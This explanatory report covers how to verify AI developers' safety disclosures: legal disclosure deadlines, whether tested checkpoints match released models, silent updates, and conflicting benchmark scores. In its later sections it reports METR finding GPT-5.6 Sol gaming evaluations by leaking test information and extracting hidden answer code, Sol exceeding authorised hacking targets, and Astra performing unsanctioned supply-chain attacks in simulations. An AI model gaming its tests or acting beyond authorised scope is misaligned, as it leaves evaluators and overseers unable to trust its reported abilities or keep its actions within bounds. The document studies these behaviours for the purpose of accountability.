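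Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing.

### What a legal deadline changes

Some laws now set the deadline that the voluntary texts lack. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a heavily changed version of an old one, to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment, so the disclosure lag cannot exceed zero days. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

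The law also answers several questions that the Seoul text leaves open:

- **Who?** The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.
- **What?** These larger developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must do this for each new model, so the ambiguity in commitment VIII doesn't arise.
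- **When?** To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The developer's label for the release makes no difference.
- **With what exceptions?** Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would harm security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify doing so, as far as the same concerns permit.

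SB 53 was not yet law when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the company can't have broken it. If the law had applied, a first card 22 days after release would have been late, regardless of the "experimental" label. Google's best defence would have been the exception for access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Google had described the release as a way to collect feedback, but it is hard to argue that a rollout to all its free users was mainly for evaluation.

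A model can also count as deployed under the law before the release date used to measure the disclosure lag. Under SB 53, OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for selected partners could count as deployment, unless its main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. A checker may therefore need separate release dates for the disclosure lag and the legal test.

Some parts of the test are still hard for outsiders to apply. Developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used in training, so it may be unclear whether a model is over the threshold. Each large developer also describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so a company that updates a model without one may be following its own definition.

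IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's RAISE Act has the same timing rule, "before, or concurrently with, deploying". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Anyone applying the act should check that they have the amended text, because the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website repeals and replaces the article that lawmakers passed in 2025, which never came into effect.

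The European Union's deadlines are earlier but less visible. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market and confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before placing it there. The European Commission's AI Office must also receive a report on the model's risks before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Because this report goes to a regulator, the lack of a public copy is not evidence that the developer missed the deadline.

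SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2026 as the year the AI Office can start enforcing the rules for new models, and 2027 for models already on the market. An older model with thin documentation could therefore be within the law while a new one with the same documentation is not.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Checking whether a developer met a legal deadline doesn't settle a dispute about what it promised to do. OpenAI met the deadline for GPT-5.3-Codex, since the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) is dated February 5, the day the model came out. The Midas Project's complaint is about the misalignment safeguards that it believes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

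Before 2026, that would have been a complaint about a voluntary policy. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The California Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which could reach millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The case could become the first test of the law.

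OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It had explained its reading of the framework in the system card, and said the model had not shown the long-range autonomy that would require the safeguards. It based this on the judgement of internal experts and on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy instead of autonomy itself. OpenAI has conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

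One dispute is over what the framework means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argues that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The other dispute is over what the model can do. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and it argues that OpenAI can't prove that the new one lacks the relevant ability. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the lack of proof doesn't show that the model has the ability.

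The dispute over wording matters under SB 53 because the law has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception applies to the ban on misleading statements, but not to the duty to comply with the framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its own ambiguous policy, it may have a good answer to a charge of misleading the public and a weaker one to a charge of failing to comply.

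OpenAI's duties also depend on whether the passage in the system card clarified the framework or changed it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but a clarification creates no such duty. To tell which it was, a checker would need the framework as it stood on February 5, since a later version might already contain OpenAI's preferred wording.

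In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed as of early October 2026. The allegation therefore remains unproven, and no court has tested OpenAI's denial.

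## Checking that the tested model is the released model

Developers often keep training a model while its safety tests are under way, so even results published on time can describe an earlier checkpoint that the public never used. A checker has to find out which version each test used, what the developer changed afterwards, and whether those changes could affect the result.

### OpenAI's o1

The best-known case is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released on December 5, 2024. In the part of the system card headed *Scope of testing*, OpenAI named two checkpoints and divided the tests between them:

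| Checkpoint | Tests |
|---|---|
| "o1-near-final-checkpoint" | Red-teaming by outsiders, and tests of dangerous capabilities under the Preparedness Framework |
| "o1-dec5-release" | OpenAI's own safety evaluations, checks of the model's written reasoning, and tests in other languages |

The tests for the most serious risks used an earlier version of o1. OpenAI said the results still applied because later training on the same base model had only made o1 better at following instructions and producing the required format. It also cautioned that the production model's exact scores could differ slightly.

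The analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 did worse than the earlier o1-preview on some of OpenAI's benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the tests had used an older checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". The blogger thezvi reproduced this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and found the explanation alarming, because the Preparedness tests are supposed to establish whether a model is dangerous before its release, and OpenAI had run them on a weaker model. Roon argued that the tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But a weaker checkpoint is a worse choice for that purpose, because it is more likely to pass.

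thezvi's criticism was right about the Preparedness tests. For other tests, he was guessing the model version from the scores. He believed that the refusal and jailbreak scores also came from an older checkpoint, and he assumed that METR, one of the outside testers, had used the final model. OpenAI's list of which tests used which version contradicts him on the refusal and jailbreak scores, and apparently on METR too.

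This may not have been his fault. He complained that OpenAI had not said in the card that some results were out of date, so either he missed the passage on the two checkpoints or OpenAI added it after he read the card. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results applied to the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer. An archived copy of the card from that week would show whether the passage was there. Without one, a checker can report what OpenAI disclosed but can't confirm that it did so on the day of release.

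### When an earlier checkpoint misleads

Testing an old checkpoint can make the released model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures and what the developer changed afterwards.

Tests of dangerous capabilities tend to understate the risk if later training made the model more capable. Later training can raise scores without teaching the model anything new about biology or hacking. Many of these tests require the model to use tools or answer in a set format, and a model that gets the format wrong can fail a task it could otherwise do. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, for reasons such as using the tools incorrectly. After the near-final checkpoint, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and formats, so a small amount of extra training could have raised the scores by more than the word "incremental"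 suggests.

OpenAI could reply that it only needed the tests to put o1 in the right risk category. It rated o1 as medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and as low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. If the near-final checkpoint was far below the next category, a modest improvement in the released version wouldn't have changed the rating. That is plausible, but outsiders would need scores for both checkpoints on the same tests to confirm it. OpenAI also described its Preparedness results as a lower bound on the risk, and thezvi objected that a release decision needs an upper bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint makes the lower bound even less informative. Rerunning a few of the tests on the released version would have shown roughly how large the gap was.

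Refusal tests run on an early checkpoint can overstate or understate the released model's risk. If the developer adds most of its refusal training late, the checkpoint will answer harmful questions that the released model would decline, so the results overstate the risk. Late training that makes the model more obliging may also weaken its refusals, in which case the earlier results understate the risk.

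A developer can also reduce a capability on purpose. Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A checkpoint from before that work might be better at hacking than the released model.

Some tests deliberately use a different version from the released model. For example, developers test a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, to learn what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. The results are useful evidence about capability, but they don't show how often the released model refuses.

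### What developers disclosed after o1

OpenAI ran far fewer tests on an early version of o3-mini than it had on an early version of o1. According to the *o3 mini system card*, only the red-teaming and two human evaluations of persuasion used a near-final checkpoint, and the other tests used the final model. To justify applying the checkpoint's results to the final model, OpenAI used the same argument as it had for o1.

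xAI disclosed less about Grok 4 Fast in September 2025. It stated in the card that it had run all the evaluations on "a near-final release checkpoint", but did not explain what it changed afterwards or why the results should carry over. It deserves some credit for mentioning the checkpoint at all. Still, a reader of the o1 card can at least ask whether better instruction-following would affect a given test, while a reader of the Grok 4 Fast card doesn't know what to ask about.

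The same card shows why a checker needs to match the system prompt as well as the checkpoint. In one passage, xAI wrote that telling the model to be honest in the system prompt reduced deception, and that it had done this in Grok 4 Fast. Further down the page, it wrote that the deployed system prompt had no explicit instruction against deception. These statements can't both be true of the same prompt. The difference matters because adding such an instruction cut the rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned first, and from 63% to 54% when it didn't. xAI publishes the prompts for its consumer products, so a dated copy might resolve the contradiction for its apps, though not necessarily for the API.

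Anthropic tests more versions than either of the other two companies. According to its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several snapshots with normal safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate to see how dangerous capabilities developed during training. For Claude Opus 4.7, it stated that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall found that some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to decide whether a model might cross a danger threshold, because it makes an underestimate less likely. But that score may come from a version that customers can't use.

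### How the AI Safety Index scored this

The fullest comparison of 2026 models comes from the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to June 3. It asked companies whether the flagship model they released was the version that had gone through the final round of safety tests. It then put an entry on this point in the sheets that its expert reviewers used for grading:

| Model | Entry in the grading sheet |
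|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Same version |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Same version |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same version |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Same version |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Changed after testing, with all changes described in the documentation |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI), DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | No entry |

The five companies with an entry are the same five that returned the institute's survey, so the table may reflect who answered more than who tested the right version. The institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

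The entry for Gemini is wrong, or at least too generous. Google chose the survey option about having described all its changes, but explained in the comment under its answer that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" after testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and had not mentioned them in the model card. Its reason for choosing the option was that it had given such details in a longer report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which it considers its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. But a report on Gemini 3 Pro can't cover changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes may well have been trivial, but outsiders would not have known to ask about them without Google's comment.

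OpenAI's position is unclear because its column in the published survey contains Google's answer almost word for word, including the remarks about "3.1 Pro". This is presumably a copying error, and it conflicts with the "same version" entry for GPT-5.5. The institute also notes that OpenAI used several pre-release checkpoints in its biological tests of GPT-5.5. This is consistent with the "same version" entry, which concerns only the final round, but it means the entry doesn't cover every score in the card.

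A "same version" entry, meaning that the company tested the model it released, is also not much help if nobody outside the company knows what the test was. Z.ai has such an entry for GLM-5, but the Future of Life Institute found no details of any evaluation of biological or chemical risks.

In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the released version of Grok 4 was the last one tested. xAI published its card six weeks after launch, and the card covered the versions then in service. The entry may therefore be accurate for August, but it can't show what xAI had tested before release.

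### The chain of custody

All of these entries depend on the developer's word. A chain of custody would let an outsider check it, and it needs three things:

1. The safety report names the exact version that the developer tested.
2. Outsiders can call that version through the API.
3. Outsiders can confirm that the system answering them is the one in the report.

Confirmation is the hardest requirement because users interact with more than the model's weights. The system may also include a system prompt, filters that block some requests, a search tool, and a router that selects which model answers. A developer can change any of these without changing the model's name. A change is a silent update if it alters how the system behaves and the developer doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and a date.

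Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 scorecard measures how close companies come to this standard. It covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run other developers' models for customers. It has four questions about hosts and a separate set of 29 about developers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, notice before a model is retired, and links between safety tests and served models.

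One person scored the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence fills more than 270 rows, each with a source, an access date and a quotation. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. The audit is useful for catching mistakes, but it is a weaker check than two independent sets of scores. When Wang and colleagues had two people score the White House commitments separately, their scores differed about a quarter of the time.

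The average developer got 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most points with 23, and Meta had the fewest with 8. Cohere got 22, but two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so it was slightly ahead of OpenAI in percentage terms (62.9% against 62.2%). The answers to individual questions are more informative than these totals:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
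| Dated or otherwise versioned names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact tested version | 1 of 9 |
| A public way to match the API's model to its safety report | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the only developer that names the tested version, and Abraham and Bucknall call this disclosure partial because some scores come from several snapshots. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has documented names that refer permanently to one version. An outsider can therefore read the name in the card and request that version, but they can't confirm that they received it, because the model name the API returns with each answer is only the provider's own claim.

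A zero on the scorecard means the company had not published a way to check, not that it had swapped the model. When no company satisfied a question, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples to reduce the risk of wrongly recording a zero.

The paper's discussion of changelogs also contains a small error of the kind a cross-checker looks for. The text has "four of nine" developers documenting changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the code in the same sentence gives the count as 3/9. The scores behind the paper are public, so readers can recount them. Without a recount, "three or four" is the safe figure to quote. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings about the chain of custody.

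### Tracing GPT-5

GPT-5 is a good test case because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. Its system card is about forty pages long and gives safety scores by category for several variants. Abraham and Bucknall tried to match those scores to a model that an outsider could call.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the tested models as "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced which scores. It came out on August 7, the date in the version's name, so a reader could reasonably guess that the tested model was the version available on launch day. The matching date doesn't confirm this, or show which of the card's labels the dated version corresponds to.

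Even if OpenAI had published the missing link, an outsider couldn't verify that the API used the same weights, filters and system prompt as the tests. OpenAI's usage policies wouldn't help, because they cover the whole service rather than a particular version.

ChatGPT users are less able than API customers to check which model they are using. OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them for each conversation. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches the usage limit. OpenAI also continuously trains the router on signals such as how often users switch models. Two people who ask the same question on the same day may therefore get answers from different models, and the rule for choosing between them can change from month to month. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version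 of a model it used.

AI models might one day keep learning while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains why this would undermine current practice, in which developers freeze a model's weights, test it and then deploy it. If the weights kept changing after release, there would be no fixed version to compare with the tested one, and safety results would need an expiry date.

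### The changing model behind "deepseek-chat"

The problem with DeepSeek is that it uses the same name for successive models. Abraham and Bucknall traced the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. At one point, DeepSeek moved both "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" to its V2.5 model but kept the names so that customers' software would remain compatible. A program written for the older models would have kept working and received answers from the new one.

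Two evaluators could therefore test "deepseek-chat" a year apart and get different results that are both correct. A reader who mistakes the alias for the name of a specific model might think the reports contradict each other.

DeepSeek recorded these replacements in its public release notes, so they weren't necessarily silent updates. A checker who knows the test date can use the notes to work out which release was probably behind the alias. This won't reveal an unannounced change to a filter or prompt, but it will rule out many false contradictions. It works only if the evaluator recorded the test date, and the report's date isn't a safe substitute.

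Other developers' changelogs are of limited use for this check because they mostly record launches and prices. Eight of the nine developers keep one, but only two explicitly point out changes that matter for safety, such as a different refusal policy.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for what developers should do when a model changes. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour under the same model name would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would go into a public log. The rules would replace vague terms like "material change", which leave the decision to the developer. The researchers admit that companies could optimise for whichever tests measure the drift. The thresholds are only illustrations so far.

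### One model, several hosts

An exact version name can still refer to different systems if several companies host the model. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a refusal rate measured through one may not hold for the other. Hosts may also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change its answers. Of seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model.

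Dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days later. A claim that the model is "no longer available" could therefore be true of Anthropic's service but not Amazon's.

The forum post *the name is not the model* compared two routes for reaching a model. On one route, the model justified about one refusal in ten by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged prompt. It never did this on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or the host may have added a hidden instruction, and a customer can't tell which. This is one person's experiment, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. An evaluator should record the host and the route along with the model's name.

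### Is there independent confirmation?

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached the same conclusion. It covers 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts, and reports that none met the full chain-of-custody standard in its public documentation.

Citing this as a second study that confirms the scorecard may be double counting. Both papers use the terms "silent updates" and "chain of custody", address nearly the same question, and examine the public documents of a small industry, so their samples very probably overlap. The smaller sample would also fit an earlier stage of the same project. Before treating the papers as separate evidence, a checker should compare their author lists and the data behind their scores. It is safer to count the finding once until the papers are shown to be independent.

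The ICML paper also reports four small experiments on how deployed systems behaved. One looked at safety responses that redirect the user instead of refusing, and another compared several services that offered DeepSeek V3. A third compared answers in different languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated the same requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. The researchers could not attribute these differences to a particular cause, because no public information tied the systems to a specific tested version.

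### What outsiders can measure

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can therefore record the hash during a test and later request the same version, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they asked for. No one else in the sample offered an equivalent.

Outsiders can at least look for signs that a closed model has changed. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before picking each token, a model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs report the logarithms of these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) describes a method that requests a single token and applies a simple statistical test to the average log probabilities. Averaging is necessary because the values usually vary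 a little even when the model hasn't changed. The method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, so it is cheap enough to run regularly on many models.

Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than cost. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. Cohere, which scored highly on the scorecard, has one of the explicit bans. The broad clauses might not apply to safety researchers, but they could still deter cautious ones. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for audits and academic work.

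Tracking that starts after the release can reveal later changes, but not whether the released model was the one in the safety report. An outside evaluator with pre-deployment access could partly solve this problem by recording the measurements during its tests and repeating them on launch day. A clear difference would show that something had changed in between, but the evaluator would need the developer's help to find out what.

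## Comparing developers' results and statements with outside evaluations

A developer and an outside evaluator can test the same released model and report different scores if one of them gives the model more time or better tools, or marks its answers more generously. A checker has to find out how each side ran its test before claiming that the scores conflict.

### When two scores can conflict

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Forlini (2026) that a benchmark score depends on the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages what it remembers. Splitting Chen's list into six conditions helps with cross-checking: model version, task set, harness, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule.

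The model version includes its settings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 (2026) generally treats the model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with a setting that does more computation in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately when it thinks the setting could affect the risk. Scores listed under one model's name can also come from another model. In the results table of OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, the scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable on two benchmarks come from Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote.

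Two evaluations can use the same benchmark but run different sets of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking web applications, because the company had trouble getting the other six to work on its systems. An outside evaluator who ran all 40 could get a different score even if neither side made a mistake.

The other conditions can change a score a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, scored 5.5% on one of OpenAI's hacking tests with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, and 30.3% on ExploitGym, which gives credit only for a working exploit, although the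 tasks in the two tests also differ.

A checker could fill in a table like this one for any two scores. The example has two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games:

| Condition | First score: 99.9% | Second score: 62.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Task set | Semi-Private set | Semi-Private set |
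| Harness | Provider Adapter | Standard |
| Computing budget | "High" reasoning effort, $18,817 | "Max" reasoning effort, $26,098 |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scoring rule | Counts actions used as well as games completed | Same |

Two of the rows differ, so the scores don't contradict each other. A checker should also be cautious when an entry is "not stated", because something that neither side published may explain the difference between two scores.

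Even if every row matches, chance can explain a small gap. On expert-level hacking tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0% (±9.8 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (±11.6 points). Those ranges overlap, so the ten-point lead could be due to chance.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In its launch post of September 3, 2026, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. A model saturates a test when it scores too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the benchmark, reports the same score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but it also reports a score of 62.7%.

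The harness explains the gap. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must select which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Better memory helped Astra much more than extra thinking did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

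OpenAI's claim is true of Astra with the adapter. The company wrote in a footnote that it had used its own harness, which changed two settings "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. That is a reasonable defence, since TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* confirms that any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's API. But OpenAI's post did not give Astra's score on the Standard harness, 62.7%. That is more than a third short of the maximum, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

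OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. Its results table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to TNW, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Astra's score is still far higher. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison. It also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so a near-perfect result isn't unique to Astra.

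The launch post also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize got that figure with the adapter. An outside evaluator's endorsement therefore needs the same check as a score.

Several smaller discrepancies have simple explanations. The draft that OpenAI sent to reporters before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%. ARC Prize got 98.6% with the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% two effort levels lower. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the highest score at any effort, so it probably switched to the higher of ARC Prize's results. Forlini gives the score in the live post as 99.99%, but by September 5 the post had 99.9%, the same as ARC Prize. François Chollet, who reviewed ARC Prize's analysis, put the Standard score at 66% in a social media post, but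 ARC Prize's published table is the better source.

TNW also writes that OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on the score, and contrasts this with ARC Prize's statement that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI did not call Astra an AGI in the launch post, so a checker would need to find where the company made that claim before comparing it with ARC Prize's statement.

### Other claims in the Astra launch post

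Some scores in OpenAI's post changed within hours. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucination, or making things up, was 4.2% at 2:23 p.m. and 2% at 5:20 p.m., and later returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and was back at 87.8% by September 5. Large swings are more likely on a small test. Scores of 97.6%, 87.8% and 78% match 40, 36 and 32 correct answers out of 41, so Claude's ten-point drop may amount to four problems.

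OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. The edits don't show which explanation is right. Some of them hurt Astra's relative position by raising the scores of two Claude models on the medical test HealthBench Professional. OpenAI had run those Claude tests itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. For each model in a results table, a checker should record who ran the test, and not assume that a rival's score came from the rival or from a public leaderboard.

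The company's explanations can also conflict. OpenAI told Forlini it was considering changing Sol's 11.5% on the hacking test back to 5.5%, because the higher score used a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. After restoring the 5.5%, it said in a footnote that the score was the result of a turn limit that customers wouldn't face. The first explanation implies that 11.5% is too high for the product on sale, while the second implies that 5.5% is too low. The full settings for both runs would show whether the explanations can be reconciled.

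Broad claims are harder to test than scores, but a checker can compare them with the evidence published alongside them. OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent" model. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking firm, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1). OpenAI also called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra leads on some coding tests in the table, but Opus 5 scores higher on Artificial Analysis's coding index (68.1 to 67.0). OpenAI left Fable 5.1's entry for that index blank, and TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads it with 70. That result may not have been available when OpenAI made the table.

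OpenAI's claim that Astra is its "most aligned model" also rests on particular tests. In one, the company gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on.) The tests are different, so both results can be true, but AISI's result is evidence against OpenAI's general claim, and it concerns a kind of behaviour that OpenAI chose to highlight.

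### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

The main problem with GPT-5.6 Sol was the scoring rule, rather than the harness, as it was with Astra. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

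Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had evaluated on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

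| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and tasks are the same. If METR counts cheating as success, the model appears to fail so few of the long tasks that the estimate far exceeds the length of any task in the test. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, which makes it useless as a measurement.

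METR considers none of the three a robust measure of Sol's abilities. Reporting that "METR measured a horizon of 11.3 hours" would therefore be misleading, even though the number is right and comes from the standard method. Quoting 270 hours as proof of a huge leap would be just as misleading. METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

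The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol "cheats more than any other model" is true only of METR's test. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The Decoder reports that on AISI's hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 ranked first with 14.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 12.6%. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the two organisations used different tasks.

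### Two disputes from 2025

When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). Earlier models had scored under 2% on the benchmark, which the research group Epoch AI curates from unpublished problems. Epoch AI later tested the o3 that OpenAI released. Because the release came months after the demonstration, the two tests may have used different versions of the model, as well as different computing budgets or problem sets. A lower score for the released model would therefore be a good reason not to apply the announced figure to it, but not enough to show that the announcement was false.

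The case also raised a question about independence, because OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath and apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day of the demonstration. A checker should note any financial ties between an outside evaluator and the developer, because they affect how strongly a matching result supports the developer's claim.

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was mainly about which version was tested. Critics objected that the variant Meta had submitted to LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, wasn't the one it released. Forlini writes that Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores by using an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" its benchmark results. His statement carries weight because he held a senior post at Meta, but the word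 doesn't show which scores he meant or what Meta did to them. A high ranking could be accurate for the submitted variant, but it would be a mistake to credit it to the model that people could download. OpenAI similarly applied an earlier checkpoint's results to the released o1.

### What system cards leave out about outside testers

For GPT-5.6 Sol, both METR's own report and OpenAI's summary of it are public. METR published its post on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI's card is dated July 9:

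| Point | METR's post | OpenAI's summary in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | "GPT-5.6 Sol" |
| Access dates and time allowed | Not given | Not given |
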